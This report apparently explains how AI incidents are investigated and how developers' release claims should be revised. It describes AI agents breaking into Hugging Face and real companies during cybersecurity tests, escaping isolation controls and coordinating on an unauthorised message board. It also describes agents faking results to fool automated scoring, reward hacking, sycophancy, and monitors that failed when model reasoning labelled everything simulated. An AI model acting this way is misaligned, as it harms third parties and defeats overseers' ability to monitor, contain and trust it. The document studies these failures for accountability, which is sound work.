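In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR. Anthropic's assessment of its own four break-ins is the other detailed investigation. The two had different evidence:

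| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety research group | Anthropic |
| Main evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged | Transcripts of the incidents, replays, analysis of the models' internal activity, and training records |
| Access to the main models | Could not run the main one | Could run them all |
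| Immediate cause | Impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to fool the scoring | A misconfigured test exposed biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Not settled | How training produced the behaviour, which was out of scope | A single root cause in training |

#### Did it happen, and which model did it?

Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but not who. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until July 20. An incident report written before then could have described the harm accurately without naming a model.

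Attributing the behavior to "OpenAI's model" would have been too vague, because two models were involved. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and that the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. Anthropic's cases involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6. That early version may behave differently from the released Opus 4.6, so its case is weak evidence about the released model.

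#### What instructions and tools did it have?

An agent's instructions can change who or what seems to be at fault. OpenAI's agents were clearly told to use one particular method, and they acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. But the test's creators estimate that roughly 30–40% of its targets can't be beaten with the permitted method, and these impossible tasks led to much of the cheating. Agents also received requests from other agents through an unauthorised message board, and may have treated them as instructions.

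Anthropic's models had less guidance. Anthropic acknowledges that none of its prompts specified which systems were off limits. In the Opus 4.6 case, the model broke its own target by accident and tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command to do so didn't work. This is partly why Anthropic is less worried about that incident than about the others.

#### Would another model have done the same?

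Anthropic replayed the decision points in three of the incidents with nine models, including the ones responsible. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed itself to an attack, it held back about 23% of the time. Most of the other models held back more than half of the time, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 always did. This suggests something was wrong with Mythos 5 in particular. But in the research model's incident, Opus 5 almost never held back.

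The answer therefore depends on the situation as well as the model. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions. An investigator who stops after finding a fault in one product may miss a fault that is common across the industry.

#### Is it one fault or many?

Anthropic's four incidents consisted of seven test runs, four of which attacked the same company in much the same way. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after communicating with one another. Counting 700 events would treat these agents as independent, so it is better to count one event and record the number of agents to show its scale.

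Incidents with the same trigger can also expose different faults. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one partner. But Mythos 5 kept explaining away signs that it was on the real internet, while Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission. Fixing the test environment would have prevented both incidents without correcting either model's fault.

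### Replaying an incident

A doctor who suspects a drug can stop it and perhaps restart it once to see whether the reaction returns. An AI investigator can restart a model from the same point many times and change one detail each time. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7:

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
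| Notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Message to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

More proof that the company was real had no effect, but evidence that the model lacked permission had a large effect. Most of the remaining 23% only read pages or data.

Mythos 5 responded differently. When it saw stronger signs of a real system just before committing to its plan, it acknowledged that the system might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time. It dropped the original plan every time only when told unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated substitute in 22% of replays.

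Reminders about which systems were in scope also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Responding to the incident by adding one line to the opening instructions might therefore have little effect over a task of nearly 2,000 actions.

Replays can also show that a reassuring outcome was lucky. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of runs. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

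#### What a model's own account is worth

When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their *chain of thought* (their written reasoning). It later withdrew that judgement and said it shouldn't have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's statements alone.

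One reason was a test in which separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence from the incident without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to be a likely sign of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the copies had to answer a direct question that the original model could ignore. But the original model ignored the question in only 27% of its actions. In another 72%, it attributed what it saw to the simulation.

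Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express. These tools can produce made-up explanations, so Anthropic doesn't treat the result as decisive.

#### The limits of replay

A replay reproduces the text that the model saw but not its environment, so another language model often has to invent the responses of websites and programs. If the replay begins after misconduct has already occurred, the model may continue it. This is a particular problem when comparing models, because a different model has to continue from actions that it might never have taken.

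Anthropic therefore also built full simulations of the situation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated at least part of the setting as fake. Nobody can tell from these results alone how often the same models would act that way against real people.

Investigators sometimes can't replay an incident because the model is no longer available. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the Hugging Face attack, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't question it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Making a dangerous model inaccessible is understandable, but it removes the best way to test explanations of what the model did. Giving investigators controlled access would be better.

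### Searching logs for similar cases

A log search can show whether an incident was isolated if the logs are complete and accurate. Wijk and colleagues estimated how much their data had missed by taking 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searching for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Capture-recapture uses the same idea of checking one set of records against another.

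The records can be false. At least 96 of the OpenAI transcripts, about 7%, contained results that agents had deliberately faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful ones would have been harder to notice. The agents said they were trying to fool the automated scoring. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the report, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

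Transcripts can also be too long for investigators to read in full. Wijk and colleagues had six days and transcripts that often ran to millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that models process. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A model from another developer would have raised less concern.

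Anthropic found a related weakness in one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. But in the research model's incident, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it. Searching logs for similar cases is therefore best done twice, once with the model's reasoning and once without.

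### Tracing the cause back to training

An explanation such as "the model reasoned in a biased way" doesn't identify what caused the bias. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found evidence that its training may have inadvertently contributed to the behavior. METR couldn't check this because training was outside the agreed scope.

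Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and one without. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic released that version, which it now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it a wider range of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

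The experiment is good evidence that these exercises help, since both models started from the same point, but it doesn't prove that leaving them out caused the incident. Anthropic also suspects *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn a high score without doing what the task intended. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a model deliberately trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and none of eight ordinary models did. Reward hacking is therefore a possible cause of such attacks, but Anthropic found no single root cause for its own incidents.

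### Which release claims the incidents affect

Both sets of events arose during testing, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. They show that the models were disposed to act in certain ways under certain conditions, but give no rate of misbehaviour in public use. To get that rate, an analyst would need

rate in use = how often the conditions occur × how often the model misbehaves under them

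Mythos 5's rate of misconduct in the simulation was 82%. If similar conditions occurred in 1 of every 1,000 customer tasks, the rate across all customer tasks would be 82 per 100,000. If they occurred in 1 of every million, it would be 0.08 per 100,000. Nobody has published how often such conditions occur, and 82% is probably too high for customer tasks, because Anthropic's simulation actively tried to provoke misconduct. Safeguards would reduce the rate further.

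The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July comprised six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about 4 per 100,000. But that rate is for cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and four of the six runs were repeats of one test.

The incidents can't contradict Anthropic's figure of fewer than 0.01% for workarounds by Mythos 5.1 in internal use, because that figure covers a different model and different tasks. They weigh against the claim "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", because a known fault did more damage than Anthropic had previously seen. They also weaken any claim that relies mainly on a clean pre-release audit, since Anthropic's audits didn't reveal a problem this severe.

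Anthropic tested the transcripts of the three main incidents against the filters that protect the public model Fable 5 and found that the filters would have blocked all three. A separate check built into its coding product would have stopped two. These results support the claim that the safeguards work, but only for attacks similar to those in the three incidents.

The Hugging Face attack mostly concerns a model that OpenAI had made no release claim about. For Sol, the attack is consistent with the high attack rate in OpenAI's honeypot test. It is more relevant to whether OpenAI can contain and monitor its own research models. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

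### What investigators need

Most incident reports contain far too little to support this kind of work. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from fields such as aviation and sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. Each calls for different records:

| Type of cause | Example | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| System: training, standing instructions, or the software around the model | A changed system prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to raise a political topic in unrelated conversations in May 2025 | Training and version history, system prompt, access to the model |
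| Context: the task, tools and information | A web page contains malicious instructions that redirect an agent | Full inputs, tool permissions and tool responses |
| Cognitive: errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | An agent misunderstands what the user asked for | Chain of thought and a log of each action |

An incident can have a cause in every row. If malicious text on a web page leads an agent to leak private data, the website, the software that failed to filter the text, and the model that followed its instructions all contributed. Ezell and colleagues point out that identifying each cause helps show who could fix what.

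Public databases rarely hold the sensitive records in the last column, so Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep them for investigators. Even complete records may not be enough to establish the cause. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

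### When developers investigate themselves

Developers hold nearly all of these records and decide who sees them. They also have an interest in blaming the test rather than the model, as Anthropic largely did in its first account. Outside investigators can help only as far as the access they are given allows.

OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine. The dates excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, but METR could say where this affected its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Wijk and colleagues admit that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions.

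Anthropic has set restrictive terms too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but didn't, and it made no redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which wasn't an incident investigation, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but readers can't check how well the evidence supports them.

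A company's investigation of its own model still has value. No outsider could have retrained Mythos 5 to test a theory about its training. OpenAI also twice invited METR back to examine more data. A company's findings are more credible when they go against its interests, so Anthropic's admission that it released the wrong version of Mythos 5 deserves more trust than its assurance that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

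Anthropic has since agreed to an investigation by METR on wider terms. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic also published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can check its interpretation of the most serious case.

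## Revising the claim

Suppose the investigation confirms that model M declares unfinished tasks done. Its developer claimed at release that this would happen in at most 3 of every 100,000 conversations. In the first month, M handles 10 million conversations, and the developer confirms 40 complaints as separate false completions. Whether the claim holds depends on how many false completions nobody reported.

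### Updating the rate

Bayesian updating combines what an analyst believed about a rate beforehand with what the new reports add. The earlier belief, called the *prior*, can take the form of a gamma distribution, the family of curves used in the simplified EBGM. Gamma(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a*/*b* and carries the same weight as having seen *a* events in *b* units of exposure. After *k* confirmed reports, the updated belief is

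Gamma(a + k, b + pN)

| Term | Meaning | Value for M |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Events in the earlier evidence | 2 |
| *b* | Exposure behind the earlier evidence, in units of 100,000 conversations | 1 |
| *k* | Confirmed reports since release | 40 |
| *N* | Exposure since release, in the same units | 100 |
| *p* | Reporting probability | Unknown |

The values of *a* and *b* assume that the developer found 2 false completions in a pre-release test of 100,000 conversations.

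The update works because the prior and the probability of the reports have the same mathematical form. If λ is the true rate, the prior is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). The expected number of reports is pNλ, and if reports arrive independently, the probability of getting exactly *k* is proportional to λ^k × e^(−pNλ). Multiplying the prior by this probability adds the exponents and gives another gamma distribution.

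The product *pN* is the effective exposure. If users report 6% of events, 10 million conversations carry as much information about the rate as 600,000 conversations that somebody checked in full. The estimates for M, per 100,000 conversations, are:

| Reporting probability | Reports alone, k/(pN) | Reports and prior, (a + k)/(b + pN) | Claim of at most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | 0.4 | Stands |
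| 13% | 3.1 | 3.0 | On the line |
| 6% | 6.7 | 6.0 | Fails |
| 2% | 20 | 14 | Fails |

Chance adds some uncertainty to each row. If the reporting probability is exactly 6%, the 95% interval from the reports alone is 4.8 to 9.1, and if it is 100%, the interval is 0.29 to 0.54. The claim clearly holds if users report more than about 18% of events and is clearly wrong if they report less than about 9.5%. The reporting rate in the median drug study was 6%, but the rate for M may be different.

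The prior matters more when a smaller share of incidents is reported, because the effective exposure shrinks while *b* stays the same. That is a reason to be careful with it. Williams and colleagues' forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75, so a simulated conversation is weaker evidence about real use than a real one. An analyst can allow for this by dividing both *a* and *b* by ten, which keeps the prior's mean at 2 but reduces its weight. At 6% reporting, this raises the estimate from 6.0 to 6.6.

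### Why more reports don't settle it

The incident rate and the reporting probability affect the number of reports only through their product. A rate of 0.4 with full reporting and a rate of 6.7 with 6% reporting both predict 40 reports, with the same spread around 40. Another month of reports at the same level would narrow the estimate of the product but leave the two explanations as plausible as before.

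Treating *p* as uncertain instead of fixing it doesn't solve this problem, because the result still depends mostly on what the analyst assumes about *p*. Suppose the analyst considers every value of *p* from 1% to 25% equally likely and uses a very vague prior for the rate. The probability that M meets its ceiling is then about 49%. If the analyst widens the range to 1–50%, the probability rises to 75% with no new reports.

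Vague assumptions can even produce a meaningless estimate. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) cites earlier work showing that the expected rate of events is infinite when *p*, the probability that an event is reported, could be anything from 0 to 1 and the rate has a standard uninformative prior. This happens because values of *p* close to zero imply an almost unlimited number of hidden events.

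Statisticians correct for under-reporting either by finding some data with complete reporting or by taking an informative prior from outside the reports. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, used such a prior for tuberculosis in Brazil, where separate studies had estimated that the authorities detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in three successive years. Because these estimates are high and consistent, the correction is small and fairly safe.

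Bradshaw and Blei studied reported assaults at 1,973 American colleges, which rose by nearly 50% from 2014 to 2018 while student numbers hardly changed. The rise could mean that there were more assaults or that more students felt able to report them. Bradshaw and Blei used a national crime survey to set priors for the assault rate and the reporting rate, and found signs that reporting had increased. But they had no complete count of assaults from any college, so they could check their model only against other reported numbers, which are a poor test of how well it separates the two rates. A developer with access to its own logs does not need to rely on priors in this way.

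### Settling it with a random audit

The developer draws 200,000 of M's conversations at random and checks them all. It finds 12 false completions, or 6 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 10.5. The whole interval is above 3, so the audit contradicts the claim. At that rate, M had about 600 false completions that month. Users reported 40 of them, so the reporting probability was about 7%, and probably between 4% and 13%.

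The result was close. With 11 events instead of 12, the interval would have started at 2.7 and the claim would not have been rejected. If the true rate is 6, an audit of this size has only a slightly better than even chance of finding the 12 events needed to reject the claim. With 500,000 conversations, the chance of rejecting it is almost nine in ten. A developer can therefore make rejection less likely by running a small audit, so the release claim should specify the sample size.

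The analyst also has to decide whether to include the pre-release test. Adding its 2 events in 100,000 conversations to the audit gives 14 in 300,000, which lowers the estimate to 4.7 per 100,000 and the lower limit to about 2.5. The combined data would no longer contradict the claim. But the claim was based on that test, so the test shouldn't also be used to defend it, and the audit is better judged alone.

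#### When the grader makes mistakes

It is impractical for people to read 200,000 conversations, so a language model would screen them first. Suppose this grader catches every false completion but also wrongly flags 1 in every 10,000 ordinary conversations. In this audit, it would produce about 20 false flags, or 10 per 100,000, which is more than three times the ceiling even if M produced no false completions.

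The grader flags about 32 conversations, the 12 real events plus 20 expected false flags. Subtracting the 20 gives the right estimate of 6 per 100,000, but the number of false flags also varies by chance. This widens the interval to roughly 1 to 13, so the audit result no longer contradicts the claim. If the developer had reported 12 raw flags from this grader, they would not have been evidence of false completions, because a perfect model would be expected to produce about 20.

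People can easily remove false positives by reading the 32 flagged conversations. Missed events are harder to correct for. If the grader catches only three-quarters of false completions, 12 confirmed events imply that about 16 occurred, but reading a few thousand unflagged conversations would almost certainly find none of the other four. The developer would have to test the grader on conversations known to contain the failure.

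#### Looking where failures are likely

For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest *stratified sampling*, or oversampling conversations where misbehaviour is more likely and then correcting for it. They propose it for simulations before release, but it would work for audits too. Suppose a quick classifier flags 1% of M's conversations as suspicious, and that group contains 80% of the false completions. Checking half of the group, 50,000 conversations, would turn up about 240 events. That implies about 480 in the whole group, so M's overall rate must be at least about 4.8 per 100,000. This sample is a quarter the size of the original but contradicts the claim much more firmly.

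The other 99% of conversations still need their own sample, because searching the suspicious group will not reveal a kind of false completion that the classifier misses entirely.

### Silence and single events

Now suppose that M's developer had received no complaints in the month's 10 million conversations. If users report every event, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03 events per 100,000 conversations. If they report 1% of events, the bound rises to 3 per 100,000, which equals the claim's ceiling. If they report less than 1%, a month without complaints can't support the claim.

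A lack of reports is evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would probably have prompted some. Suppose users report a certain failure only once in every 10,000 times it happens, perhaps because it is hard to notice. A model with 9 such failures per 100,000 conversations, three times the ceiling, would still have a 91% chance of no reports in the month. A model with 1 per 100,000 would have a 99% chance. The lack of reports favours the safer model by a factor of only 1.09, so it should hardly change anyone's view of the model's safety.

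One verified event refutes a claim that something will never happen, regardless of exposure or the reporting probability. The same is true of some claims about capability. One confirmed case of Mythos 5.1 replacing the experts a weapons programme needs would refute Anthropic's judgement that it could not do so.

Because a single case can refute a claim that a failure never happens, it must be verified thoroughly. The event must meet the case definition, involve the released version of the model and fall within the conditions of the claim. Developers should also avoid the word "never" unless they mean it. If the failure is only very rare, stating a maximum rate is more honest, and one event won't force them to abandon the claim or dispute the evidence.

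### Checking again and again

A developer that audits M every week will eventually get an alarming result by chance. If it tests each week's sample separately and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the risk of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Testing the running total each week lowers this risk, because successive totals overlap, but it could still be around 30%.

Vaccine researchers have the same problem, since they want to find a dangerous reaction within weeks of launch. Many of them use the *maximized sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT, which sets one false-alarm risk for the whole period. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula and exact thresholds. It works like this:

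1. Before monitoring starts, choose the overall false-alarm risk (usually 5%), the fewest events that may count as a signal, and a stopping point *T*. *T* is the number of events that would be expected by the end if the claim were exactly true.
2. At each check, work out the expected number of events so far, μ, and count the actual number, *c*.
3. If *c* is larger than μ, calculate LLR = μ − c + c × ln(c/μ). This log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the observed rate explains the count than the claimed rate does.
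4. If the LLR reaches the critical value, there is a signal. If μ reaches *T* first, monitoring ends without one.

Suppose M's developer audits 20,000 random conversations a week. At the ceiling of 3 per 100,000, it expects 0.6 events a week. It sets *T* at 20, which it would reach after about 33 weeks, and requires at least three events, so the critical value is 3.29. M's true rate is twice the ceiling:

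| Week | Conversations audited | Expected at the ceiling (μ) | Found (*c*) | LLR | Signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 3 | 6 | 1.16 | No |
| 10 | 200,000 | 6 | 12 | 2.32 | No |
| 15 | 300,000 | 9 | 18 | 3.48 | Yes |

By week 10 the developer has the same data as in the one-off audit, 12 events in 200,000 conversations. Those data contradicted the claim in a single planned test, but they don't at the tenth of a series of checks, because the developer has had nine earlier chances to raise a false alarm. Checking repeatedly takes five weeks longer here, but it catches a much worse model much sooner. By Kulldorff and Silva's calculations, if M's rate were three times the ceiling, this test would be almost certain to signal, after about four weeks on average. If the rate were only 1.5 times the ceiling, the test would miss the problem about half the time.

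The minimum number of events prevents overreaction at the start. Without it, a single false completion in the first 330 or so conversations would trigger a signal. Kulldorff and Silva found that waiting for more events can also make the test faster, because ruling out very early signals allows a lower threshold later. They consider a minimum of three to six events reasonable.

#### How it has worked for vaccines

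Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, who all work for Pfizer, review 18 vaccine studies that used frequent checks of this kind, most of them with some version of MaxSPRT (*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, 2025). They also describe two early successes. In 2005, spontaneous reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, increased after the launch of the meningitis vaccine Menactra. Sequential monitoring of health records found no association, and vaccination continued. The same programme detected an increased risk of seizures from a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, which led to a recommendation to give the chickenpox vaccine separately.

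Early signals can also disappear with further monitoring. The shingles vaccine Shingrix at first appeared to carry a fivefold risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome, but the increase did not last. Gandhi and colleagues note that the first people to get a vaccine are often at higher risk, and that these quick analyses make only limited adjustments for such differences. Only six of the 18 studies followed up with a more rigorous evaluation. A signal from a weekly AI audit should likewise prompt a larger audit, unless the harm is too serious to wait for the results.

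MaxSPRT needs a known value for μ, so it suits audits much better than complaints. With complaints, μ depends on the reporting probability, so one widely shared article could trigger a signal. Like the screening measures, the test assumes events are independent.

Another assumption is that the data used in an earlier test do not change afterwards. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls this the "anchoring assumption". Health records violate it because hospitals file some of them late, so some vaccine studies wait 12 weeks for the data to settle. A developer's logs are complete almost at once, but if the developer improves its grader in week 8 and rescores the first seven weeks, the stated false-alarm risk no longer holds.

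### Choosing the response in advance

A contradicted claim can lead to anything from a corrected number to the withdrawal of the model. If the developer waits for the result before choosing, it will be tempted to pick whatever costs least. It can instead publish rules such as these with the original claim:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The rate is above the ceiling everywhere, but the harm is minor | Restate the figure, with the old one beside it |
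| The rate is above the ceiling in one kind of use | Narrow the claim and warn the affected customers |
| The harm is serious, and a safeguard can prevent most of it | Add the safeguard and repeat the audit |
| The harm is serious, and no available safeguard works | Withdraw the model or return to the previous version |

Of the possible responses, restating the figure is the easiest to abuse. A developer that raises its ceiling from 3 to 10 after finding a rate of 6 has made its claim true without making anyone safer. If the developer set the original ceiling because more failures would be unacceptable, raising it isn't an adequate response.

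A developer needs new data to narrow its claim. Suppose 9 of the 12 false completions in M's audit came from long tasks, which made up a tenth of the sample. The rate per 100,000 conversations was 45 for long tasks and 1.7 for everything else, so the developer might restrict its claim to other uses. But 3 events in 180,000 conversations give a 95% upper bound of 4.3 per 100,000, which is too high to support a ceiling of 3. The developer also chose the dividing line after seeing the results, and almost any set of 12 events will look concentrated somewhere. It should check the narrower claim on a fresh sample, which would need about 260,000 conversations to support the ceiling if it also contained three events.

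A new safeguard changes what the claim is about. If a filter now catches half of M's false completions before users see them, the claim is about M with the filter, so the audit has to sample what users receive.

The evidence a developer should require before responding to an incident report depends on how easily it can undo the response. Withdrawing a drug can leave patients without treatment for months, while returning to an earlier model may take a day. Moderate evidence therefore more easily justifies a temporary return to the previous model than the withdrawal of a drug, provided the previous model doesn't have the same fault.

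### Periodic reports and updated safety cases

Drug companies have to revisit their safety claims even when nobody has raised a concern. In the EU, a company normally submits a periodic safety report every six months for the first two years after launch, then yearly for two years, and every three years after that. In each report, the company estimates how many patients have taken the drug, lists new and closed safety signals, and reassesses whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. The conclusions can lead to changes in the official product information.

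Proposals for AI safety cases also include ways to revise them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as a living document that the developer updates regularly or when an event, such as a new jailbreak, triggers a review. The developer would also track measurements that bear on each claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists further triggers: an update to the model, a jump in its capabilities, a wider deployment, or new information about threats. It warns that even a good safety case "degrades silently" without a mechanism of this kind.

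The most concrete version comes from self-driving vehicles. The safety standard UL 4600 requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that could reveal a violation of a claim in the safety case. M's weekly audit would qualify. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) reported no known published template for building these indicators into a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has since proposed one for AI systems that keep changing. The template links individual claims to indicators that have alert thresholds, and adds incident trends, comparisons with earlier versions and controls for rolling back an update. Every piece of evidence is dated and traceable to a version.

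Triggers are useful because a model can change in a day, and a six-monthly report would miss much of what happens while it is deployed. But somebody has to notice a trigger, and the developer usually decides whether one has occurred. A fixed schedule removes that discretion, because a missing report is obvious. It makes sense to use both, with scheduled reports weeks rather than months apart. A trigger also needs a numerical threshold, because "new threat intelligence" could mean one alarming post or a hundred confirmed cases, whereas it is hard to dispute whether an LLR has reached 3.29.

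### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI withdrew a model update because of how it behaved in use in April 2025. The update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, markedly *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of why the company released it:

| Check before release | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
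|---|---|---|
| Standard tests | Generally good | None of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the update | It measured approval, which flattery can increase |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |

The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users seeking harmful help. OpenAI did test for invented facts and deception, but mainly to track progress.

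The company had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users' approval therefore counted in both training and testing, so a model that learned to flatter could do well in both. Adding users to the trial would not have helped, because it was measuring the wrong thing.

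The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Many users soon complained. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes users who found that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, and even supported delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

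OpenAI responded quickly and sensibly, adding a partial safeguard within hours and then withdrawing the update without waiting to find the exact cause. But it had made no claim about how often GPT-4o would flatter people, so there was no figure to contradict, and it gave no rate of sycophantic replies before or after the rollback. The change was obvious and affected a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and that was enough to settle the matter. A subtler change might have lasted much longer, because people who enjoy being flattered have little reason to complain.

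The revisions were to the release process. OpenAI said it would:

- treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good
- add tests for sycophancy to its release checks
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first
- announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

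OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Someone counting incidents could have had trouble telling which version of GPT-4o a complaint from that week was about.

### Revisions published since

In September 2026, OpenAI appears to have acted on the promise to block releases when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become less lazy but worse in two respects: it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without the user's permission. This is a change of practice, since in 2025 OpenAI released an update with good overall results despite its testers' doubts. However, the faults were found before release, so we can infer little about how OpenAI would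 respond to similar evidence from customers.

OpenAI now keeps a public change log for the GPT-6 Astra system card. Six days after the card came out, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of the alignment tests. It later corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. Dated corrections like these let readers see which version of a claim applied when an incident happened. But these corrections came from rechecking the tests, and none of the six entries up to September 29 reports a rate of misbehaviour measured in use.

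Williams and colleagues come closest to publishing such a revision, because they compared their forecasts with real use. They suggest that developers put both the forecasts and the comparisons in system cards. A developer whose forecast was as far off as theirs on calculator hacking would have to restate a claim.

Individual incidents are also becoming easier to find. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* described how the company would track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour, and included six reports from the previous six months. The framework covers models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Six cases could refute a claim that models never behave in these ways. To test a claim that they do so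 below a certain rate, readers would also need to know how many tasks OpenAI searched to find the six cases.

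## Judging present AI incident reporting by these requirements

The number of tasks that OpenAI searched is only one of the things missing from present incident reports. A reporting system that could correct release claims would need:

- a case definition that two people would apply in the same way
- near misses as well as harms, because severe harms are usually too rare to count
- the version of the model involved
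- exposure, so that a count can become a rate
- access for investigators who don't work for the developer
- publication, at least of the counts
- a duty to revisit the release claim when evidence goes against it.

### The laws in force in December 2026

| Law | Whom it covers | Status | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Applies | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
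| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Postponed, mostly to December 2027 | 2, 10 or 15 days |
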